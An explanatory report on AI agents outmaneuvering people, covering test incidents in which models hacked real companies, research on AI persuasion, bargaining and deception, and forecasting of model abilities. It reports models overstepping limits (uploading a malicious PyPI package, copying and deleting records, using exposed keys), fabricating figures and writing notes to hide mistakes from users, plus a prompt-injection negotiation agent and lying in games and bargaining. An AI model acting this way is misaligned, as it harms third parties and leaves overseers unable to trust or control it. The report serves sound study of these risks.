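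Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company while looking for a fictional one with a similar name. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records. It had identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model checked whether its surroundings were real, concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet, and broke into other people's accounts. It stopped when it detected its mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding that it had no way to abort its task.

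Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection that most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, after editing the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model wrote more often that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 shown the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the record, were much more likely to recognize that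 the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had recklessly pursued its task despite the risk of harm.

Anthropic and OpenAI each had the models' written reasoning, but both had to revise their first explanation of why the models acted as they did within two months. If developers find it this hard to explain a model's behavior afterwards, they are unlikely to be able to predict it in detail.

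The Claude incidents also differed from the attack on Hugging Face in that each involved one model working alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. METR, which has separately reviewed Anthropic's wider risk report, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

### Were people outwitted?

| Case | Did the developer foresee this kind of act? | Did it foresee this act? | Did the system outwit people or use a gap? |
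|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Yes, which is why it isolated the test | No | Both |
| Claude Mythos 5 and PyPI | Partly, from milder recklessness in earlier tests | No | A gap let it out, then it fooled outsiders |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and the similar name | Partly | No | Mostly a gap, as nobody had said which targets were allowed |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Partly | No | A gap let it out, then it beat outsiders' defenses |
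| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Partly | No | A gap let it out, and it could not abort the task |

The third question is hardest to answer for the Hugging Face attack. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar called the attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story". McKerchar has a good point, since OpenAI hadn't switched on its usual monitoring and restarted the tests without understanding what had gone wrong in June. This carelessness made the attack possible, but it would not have got the agents into Hugging Face on its own. The agents also found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's makers had known about, in systems that professionals were actively defending.

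The Claude models' test environment was already open, so they didn't have to break out of it. They did have to get past the defenses of the organizations they attacked, but their task in the exercises was to do this to a practice target. The main thing Anthropic failed to foresee was how the models would judge their situation. It had seen milder versions of the same faults, but its testing before release "did not anticipate" these incidents. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world.

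Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Presumably neither developer expected its model to attack them, since testers don't choose real businesses as practice targets. The break-ins alone don't show whether the models outwitted anyone or just found a security gap.

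But the cases suggest that this kind of act was foreseeable. Five companies, including the security company Xbow, had much the same accident. Each might have been better prepared if the others had reported theirs sooner.

### OpenAI's list of misbehavior

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing cases of unexpected behavior under a new reporting framework. Most of the first six came from development and testing, and several did not involve hacking. One agent was asked to list large lakes and cite a web source. It found the right answer with a program, then uploaded its own file to the internet so it could cite that. Another agent, looking for earnings figures for a county in California, used somebody's exposed access key without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up (IT-Online, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*, 2026).

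Two cases involved the notes that a model writes to itself to continue a long task. During training, many copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote themselves instructions to hide mistakes from the user. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that an unreleased model added instructions to ignore its normal constraints and described itself as "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots". Agents in the Hugging Face attack seldom seemed to have people in mind when they deceived, but the notes about hiding mistakes from the user are a reason not to generalize from that attack.

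The lake case is ordinary specification gaming, a familiar kind of behavior even if nobody would have guessed that particular trick, and nobody was trying to stop the agent. The strange self-description is harder to classify. It was surprising, but it served no obvious purpose in the task, so it isn't an example of outmaneuvering anyone.

By mid-October, the list had grown to 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI rated two of the newest cases "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them. In June, an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age.

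The list can't show how often agents misbehave. OpenAI prioritizes new mechanisms and findings that challenge its assumptions, so it picks cases partly because they are surprising. It has also warned against treating the reports as evidence of frequency. Some cases may also be missing. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI acknowledged certain incidents only after outsiders had made them public.

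### Would this happen outside a test?

The Hugging Face attack and the four Claude incidents each began with an instruction to hack something, given to a model without its usual safeguards. They therefore can't show how often the versions sold to the public would do the same in ordinary use. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely, and says the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it has studied in depth.

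After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into systems outside its task. The rate of break-ins could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. If the same factor had applied in July, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. Even seven might have been too many, because a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way in.

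Unexpected behavior can also be rare overall but common in particular conditions. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July involved six of the 141,006 runs it had searched, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

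Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the internet in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings weren't real. When a model suspects it is being tested, its ordinary behavior is harder to predict from the test, because it might act differently when it believes the consequences are real.

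## Can AI outmaneuver people in argument, bargaining and deception?

By 2026, AI could out-argue champion debaters in text conversations and bargain about as well as trained business students. There is less evidence that it can deceive people. These contests matter because the opponent is a person and there are hardly any rules, so a chatbot can use any fact, joke or lie that fits in a message.

### Debating with GPT-4

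For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran 600 online debates with 900 people. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4 on a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms, and rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5 before and after. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

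When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%. An 81% increase means GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater about 64% of the time, leaving out ties. Without the facts, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

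Salvi's team originally concluded that GPT-4 did better with the personal facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues later reported a calculation error in that comparison in *Author Correction* (September 2026). The corrected difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.07). GPT-4 with personal facts still beat ordinary people, but the experiment can't show that the facts were the reason.

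### Paid persuaders and wrong answers

GPT-4's human opponents had no financial stake in the debate. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered people money. Their 1,242 participants included quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers, and persuaders, who earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. That answer was wrong on about half of the questions.

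People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. Accuracy fell to 62% when paid human persuaders promoted wrong answers, and to 55% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, a drop about twice as large. Claude also helped more when it promoted the right answers, raising accuracy to 82%, compared with 78% for human persuaders.

Claude's advantage over human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each quiz question, mostly on questions where Claude was promoting a wrong answer. Quiz takers who had seen through one of these attempts followed Claude's advice 61% of the time afterwards, down from 73%. Seeing through a human persuader made almost no difference. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was significantly better than people only at promoting wrong answers. Liu's team had to compare it with the human persuaders from the earlier experiment.

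### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

Most people are not skilled persuaders, even when paid. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, along with canvassers from a British fundraising firm. They also held a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and kept roughly the best tenth. The most successful persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

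The people being persuaded rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows the average change in points, compared with people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Preparation | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
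| Professional canvassers | The topics a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, and a say in the topics | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 to 14 |

After Hackenburg's team allowed for chance, none of the 275 individual human persuaders in the first two experiments beat the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

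A final experiment tested whether people would also donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21 pence.

AI's skill at changing opinions may be a poor predictor of its skill at changing behavior. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but they saw no correlation between its effects on attitudes and its effects on actions. Earlier comparisons of AI and human persuaders gave conflicting results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to differences in context.

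### What made the AI persuasive

The best evidence comes from an experiment with no human persuaders, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and told the models to use one of eight strategies. Giving facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from psychology, including appeals to the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction.

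Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Similarly, in a later experiment on charity appeals, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals by GPT-4.5 outperformed those by human writers whether or not they were tailored to the reader.

In the contest with debaters, the AI's main advantage was speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. It was then about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who had an average of nine years' experience in competitive debating.

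The debaters were probably slower than they would be in real life because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaign team with a file of ready-made answers might close some of the gap.

More claims also meant more false ones. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were broadly accurate, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to argue with information. Hackenburg's team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims, compared with about one in an average condition.

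The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. They also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind the most, and sent the person that reply. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 percentage points less accurate. As in specification gaming, the score counted only the change in opinion, so it didn't discourage false claims.

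In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### How long the effects last

One month after the 2025 conversations, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again asked participants in the later experiments for their opinions, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

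After five months, 14% of the effect on opinions remained. Only about 1% would have been left if it had kept fading at the rate of the first month. This suggests that the fading slows down, although the two sets of experiments used different models.

Other effects disappeared. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), one conversation with a chatbot that presented the views of a political party's supporters changed people's attitudes, but the change did not last.

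Short-lived effects are a serious limitation for a political campaign that needs votes in six months, but they matter less when people decide on the spot. The donors had already given their money, even if their enthusiasm later faded. Similarly, an agent that needs an engineer to approve a single request has to be convincing for only a minute.

All these figures come from paid participants, and the policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg's team doubts it would be easy to hold people's attention that long outside a study. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters, but voters can stop replying.

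### Bargaining

Suppose the owner of a building would accept any price above $100,000 and a buyer would pay up to $120,000. Negotiators call the $20,000 between these limits the pie. At a price of $108,000, the seller gets 40% of it and the buyer gets 60%.

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 negotiated the price of a property against business students who had just finished a negotiation course at an elite American university. Over 68 negotiations, it captured an average of 60.3% of the gains available from a deal. However, GPT-5 was always the buyer, so part of its lead may have come from the role.

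The students did better in a job negotiation that covered several issues, a kind of task for which they had just received extra training. The researchers randomly assigned the roles of recruiter and candidate. In 40 negotiations, the students took 53.8% of the pie, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

The best models also performed close to people in other comparisons. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people trading with each other made similar total gains to several frontier models trading among themselves. Smaller models did much worse. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that sellers running on models such as GPT-4.1-nano often revealed the lowest price they would accept, despite instructions not to.

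In the largest study of AI bargaining, agents mostly negotiated with one another. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people around the world to write instructions for the agents. Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in results came from the instructions. By the time the study appeared in a journal in June 2026, the agents had negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

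Friendly agents reached more deals, while dominant ones got better terms when they reached a deal. One agent, told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, did poorly because its opponents kept walking away. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for every negotiation by working out its goals, its limits and the value of each issue.

Another agent, Inject+Voss, used a trick that depends on the opponent being an AI. It sent a message that looked like an official system instruction, asking the other agent to list its opening, middle and final offers and assuring it that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. This technique, called prompt injection, was very good at extracting value, though opponents rated Inject+Voss among the worst agents to deal with. MIT Sloan points out that a person would probably recognize such a request as inappropriate.

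People also negotiated with these agents, but Vaccaro and colleagues' early results from those sessions are about how people rated the agents, not who got the better deal.

People can also lose out when AI negotiates for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold real goods for the company's staff, who could not step in once trading began. Stronger models got better deals for the people they represented.

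### Cicero and games of deception

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Players are free to break their promises. In 2022, researchers at Meta reported in the journal *Science* that their program Cicero could play the game at a human level.

Unlike earlier game-playing programs, Cicero had to talk to other players. On each turn, it used the board and the conversation so far to predict what every player was likely to do. A planning program looked for moves that would work well against those predictions. Cicero's language model then wrote a message to match its planned moves and the moves it was trying to get the other player to make. Filters blocked messages that made no sense or gave away too much.

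Cicero averaged a score of 25.8% over 40 online games, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

Meta said it had trained Cicero to be largely honest. Park and colleagues disputed this in *AI deception* (2024), citing a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, promised to defend England there, and then told Germany it was ready to attack. Because Cicero's messages matched its plans at the time, it could make a promise in good faith and break it a turn later. This account doesn't explain the promise to England, which came after the plan to attack.

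Cicero may not have owed its success to deception. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games between people and Cicero for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). Cicero consistently beat the people, but the researchers concluded that it won through better strategy and was still weak at persuasion and deception.

More recent language models can play such games without a separate planning program. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful deceiver in a series of Diplomacy games between models that the media company Every organized in 2025. It won one game after Claude Opus 4 abandoned an ally in return for a promised four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 models play a version of *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors try to avoid detection. Models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at spotting deception.

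Models lie in business negotiations as well as in games of betrayal. When Zhu and colleagues had models bargain with one another, the lie rate, as scored by an AI judge, was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23% in negotiations over several issues to 50% when only the price was at stake. Price-only negotiations rely heavily on claims the other side can't check, such as a rival offer. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the value at stake.

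In all three recent experiments, the victims were other models. The experiments show that language models will deceive when it helps them win, but not that people would fall for it. The quiz is better evidence that people would, though the deception worked less well as they gained experience of it.

### Familiar tactics, applied tirelessly

Very few of the winning tactics would have surprised an experienced negotiator or debater. NegoMate prepared carefully, as textbooks have recommended for decades, but it did so before every one of its nearly 400 negotiations. The most persuasive chatbots gave people a lot of facts. Even prompt injection, which has no real equivalent among people, was already a well-known attack on language models.

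Hackenburg and colleagues also predicted the overall result, writing in 2025 that AI might surpass even elite human persuaders because it could produce so much information so quickly. Their later experiments with debaters confirmed this. Tailoring messages to each person's weaknesses, which many people had worried about instead, added very little.

Knowing the tactic in advance did not help the debaters much. Their coaching tool let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. No debater can learn to type 294 words in a second, whereas Go professionals could learn better moves from AlphaGo and improved after studying them.

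The listener has a similar problem. An AI that makes 37 claims in 14 minutes makes one about every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check. Realizing that the opponent is an AI may not help either. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people facing GPT-4 correctly identified it about three-quarters of the time, and people who thought they were debating an AI moved further toward their opponent's position than those who thought they were debating a person.

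## Can a model's abilities be predicted before it is built?

Developers can forecast quite accurately how well a planned model will predict text on average, but which tasks it will be able to do is much harder to forecast. This matters for safety because a developer that knew its next model would be able to break into servers could strengthen its test environment before training began, instead of after an incident.

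### What scaling laws predict

A model's loss is the average penalty it receives for its next-word predictions over a large amount of text. A scaling law is a fitted curve relating the loss to the model's size, data or computing power. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which is, with the letters changed,

loss = E + A/p^a + B/d^b.

Here p is the number of weights and d is the amount of training text. Researchers find the other five numbers by training small models and fitting the curve to their losses. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model became, because nobody can always predict the next word.

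The computing power needed for training grows in proportion to p × d, since the whole network runs on every piece of text. If both exponents are 0.3, a developer with 100 times as much computing power as before should use ten times as many weights and ten times as much text. Each fraction then shrinks by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2, so the part of the loss above E halves. Another hundredfold increase would halve it again.

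*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) notes that scaling curves for the loss span more than seven orders of magnitude. But the loss is an average over every kind of text. Addition problems make up a tiny part of a model's training text, so learning to add might barely change the loss. A developer could therefore predict a planned model's loss to two decimal places without knowing whether the model will be able to add.

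### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of examples. In a typical one, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain scale, then do much better. The table shows where four of these abilities appeared. GPT-3 was an OpenAI model, and LaMDA and PaLM were Google's.

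| Ability | Model | Weights | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10^19 |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10^22 |
| Answering exam questions on 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word means the same thing in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

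The first two rows show that the threshold depends on more than the ability itself. Eight-digit addition is harder than three-digit addition, yet it appeared in a model with about 1/300 as many weights, because researchers had trained that model to write out its steps. Wei and colleagues therefore warn against treating any threshold as fixed, since better data or a better method can lower it.

The last row is a case where experts wrongly explained a model's failure. When GPT-3 did no better than chance on the test of word meanings, its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a different kind of network. PaLM later passed the test without that change, mainly because it was bigger.

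A few months before Wei's paper, Ganguli and colleagues described the same contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argued that developers have an incentive to build larger models quickly, because they can be confident that the models will be better overall, even though they can't easily anticipate what will happen when people start using them.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

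*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task counts as a success only if all ten steps are right. If a model gets each step right with probability q, and its mistakes are independent, it succeeds with probability q^10.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
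|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column shows the models improving all along, but someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the ability had emerged suddenly near the bottom of the table.

Schaeffer's team tested this on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When an answer earned credit only if every digit was right, ability seemed to jump abruptly in the larger models. Performance improved smoothly with model size when the team scored the same answers by how many changes would correct them.

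Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, so on a 100-question test it would score zero about 90% of the time and look like a model with no ability. When Schaeffer's team generated more test questions, even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance.

The team also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks. Over 92% of those claims involved one of two scoring rules: an exact match with the right answer, or a point for choosing the right option on a multiple-choice question. For LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the team used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. The team also produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough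 scoring rule.

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, publicized this work under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The experiments support only a weaker claim, that existing models' scores on existing tasks look smoother under a different scoring rule. A smooth curve through those scores isn't enough to forecast what an unbuilt model will do.

### What smooth curves leave out

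The jump is real for the person who relies on the result. A payment goes to the wrong account even if nine of the ten digits in the account number are right. If breaking into a server takes ten steps, a rise in an agent's success rate from 3% to 90% matters a great deal to the server's owner, even if the agent improved gradually at each step.

Long tasks also magnify small errors in a forecast. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 100-step task 13% of the time. At 99% it completes the task 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. A forecast that was wrong by one percentage point per step could be wrong by a factor of almost three for the whole task. Forecasting is harder still because real agents sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, and then do better than these figures suggest.

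Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because a model gets the point only if it gives the right option a higher probability than every wrong one. If it gives the right option 40% and the three wrong options 20% each, it scores the point, but if one wrong option gets 45%, it doesn't. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the model will divide its probability among the wrong options, which a curve of the right option's probability doesn't show.

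Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers improved in small models while the scores stayed near chance. But they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would rise.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two sets of exam questions using the Brier score and the probability given to the right answer. Both measures, like the ordinary score, began to improve only after the model's pre-training loss fell below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, disputes that such changes make the jumps vanish, citing tasks such as arithmetic with remainders and questions about the periodic table.

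Larger models do worse on some tasks, and on others performance falls and then recovers as models grow. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which performance improved reliably with scale on as few as 39% of tasks.

### Why two identical models can differ

Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Developers usually train a large model only once because of the cost, so they don't find out what a different seed would have produced.

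In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that failed, although they had the same design and had learned from the same kind of examples.

Single-layer networks never succeeded. At three layers, a group of successful networks appeared abruptly, which suggests the task requires some minimum capacity. Most three-layer networks still failed, and the chance of success rose gradually as networks got larger.

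This can produce a jump that is weak evidence about the effect of size. Suppose the chance of learning a task is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one, and a developer trains one of each. There is a 32% chance that only the large model learns it, and a 32% chance that only the medium and large models do. So two developers following the same recipe could report that the ability emerged at different sizes. There is also a 20% chance that one of the models learns the task and a larger one doesn't.

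Zhao and colleagues saw the same split in real language models, on the exam questions covering 57 subjects. They randomized part of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, and trained it further on a mixture of news articles and exam questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored almost zero. At 10%, some copies still scored almost zero, while others reached 25% or more, where 25% is the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, every copy scored roughly 25% or more. With a model three times as large, every copy reached that level when exam questions made up only 10% of the mixture.

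The copies that scored almost zero had not learned to answer in the required format, so the experiment mainly shows that chance can decide whether a model learns to take a test. It is weaker evidence about whether the model learns the material. A separate experiment on English grammar comes closer to showing a real difference in understanding. To turn "The dog that can bark will sleep" into a question, you move "will" to the front. A network that has learned to move the first helping verb instead will produce "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules. Among networks with six layers, most seeds produced a network that used the right rule every time, and some produced one that used the wrong rule every time.

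The scoring rule can't explain these splits, because they remained when the researchers measured the loss on the test questions instead of scoring answers as right or wrong. The training loss, which is the quantity scaling laws predict best, showed no such split, so a developer who looked only at that would have had no sign that the models differed.

### What changes inside the model

Language models contain many attention heads, each with an attention pattern, the set of weights that determines how much the head draws on each earlier word when processing the current one. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connected sudden learning to particular attention patterns.

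One study tested five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million weights, and each was trained ten times with different random seeds. In one task, the model saw the numbers from 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. Every model of the two largest sizes eventually learned the task, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In an individual model, the probability of the right answer stayed very small for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

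Baherwani's team then put the attention patterns from the copy saved just after the jump into the copy saved just before it. Changing only 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. One of the important heads had learned to look at the previous word, and another to find the word to copy. Because the researchers changed the patterns directly, this is much better evidence of a cause than seeing the patterns and the ability appear together.

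In a simpler artificial task, where researchers knew the ideal pattern in advance, a network trained without guidance made no progress for long periods and then improved in sudden steps. Nudging the network toward that pattern made learning smooth and almost instant. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt internal changes, which appeared at the same point in several continuous measures.

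Developers can't yet use these findings to forecast a model's abilities. Baherwani's team had to take the patterns from a model that had already learned the task, and nobody knows in advance which patterns a new ability will need. Copying a number is also a very simple skill. Finding a way into a server may depend on many patterns that form at different times, so that ability could improve more gradually.

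### Forecasting from smaller models

A small model that scores zero on a test might be close to passing it or far from it. One way to find out is to make the test easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues gave models part of a worked solution to each problem, either its beginning or a version with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model influenced each word the tested model chose.

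They found that a bigger hint has much the same effect as a bigger model. In simplified form, with invented numbers, their formula might be

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(2C + 5H − 6)),

where C is the number of tenfold increases in computing power since the smallest model and H is the size of the hint, from 0 to 1. Without a hint, the smallest model scores 0.2% and the next one 1.8%, so a short test could easily miss the difference. With H at 0.8, they score 12% and 50%. Those scores are high enough to fit the curve, which then predicts that a model with 1,000 times the smallest one's computing power will score 50% with no hint.

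The best test of the method used Delphi, a series of open models trained with the same recipe, and a benchmark of school math problems. Van Adrichem's team used only models trained with at most 10^20 operations to forecast the score of a model trained with 10^23, and came within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across five model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

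The hints helped most when the ordinary method had very little data. The ordinary curve, fitted to the two smallest models in one family, predicted a score close to 100% for the largest, which scored 12%. The forecast that used the hints was off by 3 points.

Chance differences between training runs also affected these forecasts, as Zhao's results suggested they would. For Delphi, the average error was 3.3 points when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged results across several seeds at most sizes, and 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each size. A developer who wants a good forecast may therefore have to train each small model several times.

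The method has had little testing so far. PaLM, a 2022 model, took 25 times as much computing power to train as the largest Delphi model. Van Adrichem's team also left out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, so the results don't show how often hints would predict a jump that never comes. And two of the three methods need worked solutions, which don't exist for unsolved problems.

For an agent, a hint could be the first part of a successful attempt, which the agent would then finish. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest this but haven't tried it. It could be valuable for dangerous abilities, since they estimate that a single run of a frontier model on one of AISI's hacking tests costs $3,000 to $5,000.

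Another method is to fine-tune small models, which means training them further on the task itself. In 2024, Snell and colleagues did this with varying amounts of task data and fitted a curve to the results. Some models acquired an ability at a smaller size than usual. Zhao and colleagues point out that this suggests these models had enough capacity for the task but had seen too few examples of it. Fine-tuning can therefore reveal abilities that a small model is able to learn, but it also changes the model the developer wanted to learn about.

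Lourie and colleagues worked on the more basic problem that scaling laws fitted to very small models are often wrong. Two influential studies even disagreed about how to divide computing power between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the number of weights should grow much faster than the amount of text, and developers then trained several large models on too little text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that weights and text should grow at the same rate.

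Lourie's team attributes unreliable scaling laws mainly to poor tuning. Before training, a developer must choose settings such as how much to adjust the weights at each step, and small models are very sensitive to them. The team fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million weights, then tested the forecasts on a model with 268 million. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

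About 8% of random settings brought the smallest models close to their best loss, compared with 28% for models with 134 million weights. Trying four settings therefore gives a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smallest models and a 73% chance for the larger ones. The small models will tend to look worse than they are, which bends the curve. Trying hundreds of settings is practical at this scale, since the smallest models train in under an hour on a single chip.

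These experiments forecast the loss, and Lourie and colleagues caution that small errors still add up when a curve extends far beyond the data. To draw conclusions about abilities, they rely on earlier evidence that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same abilities. A developer can use this to predict that two designs will be equally capable, but not what either will be able to do.

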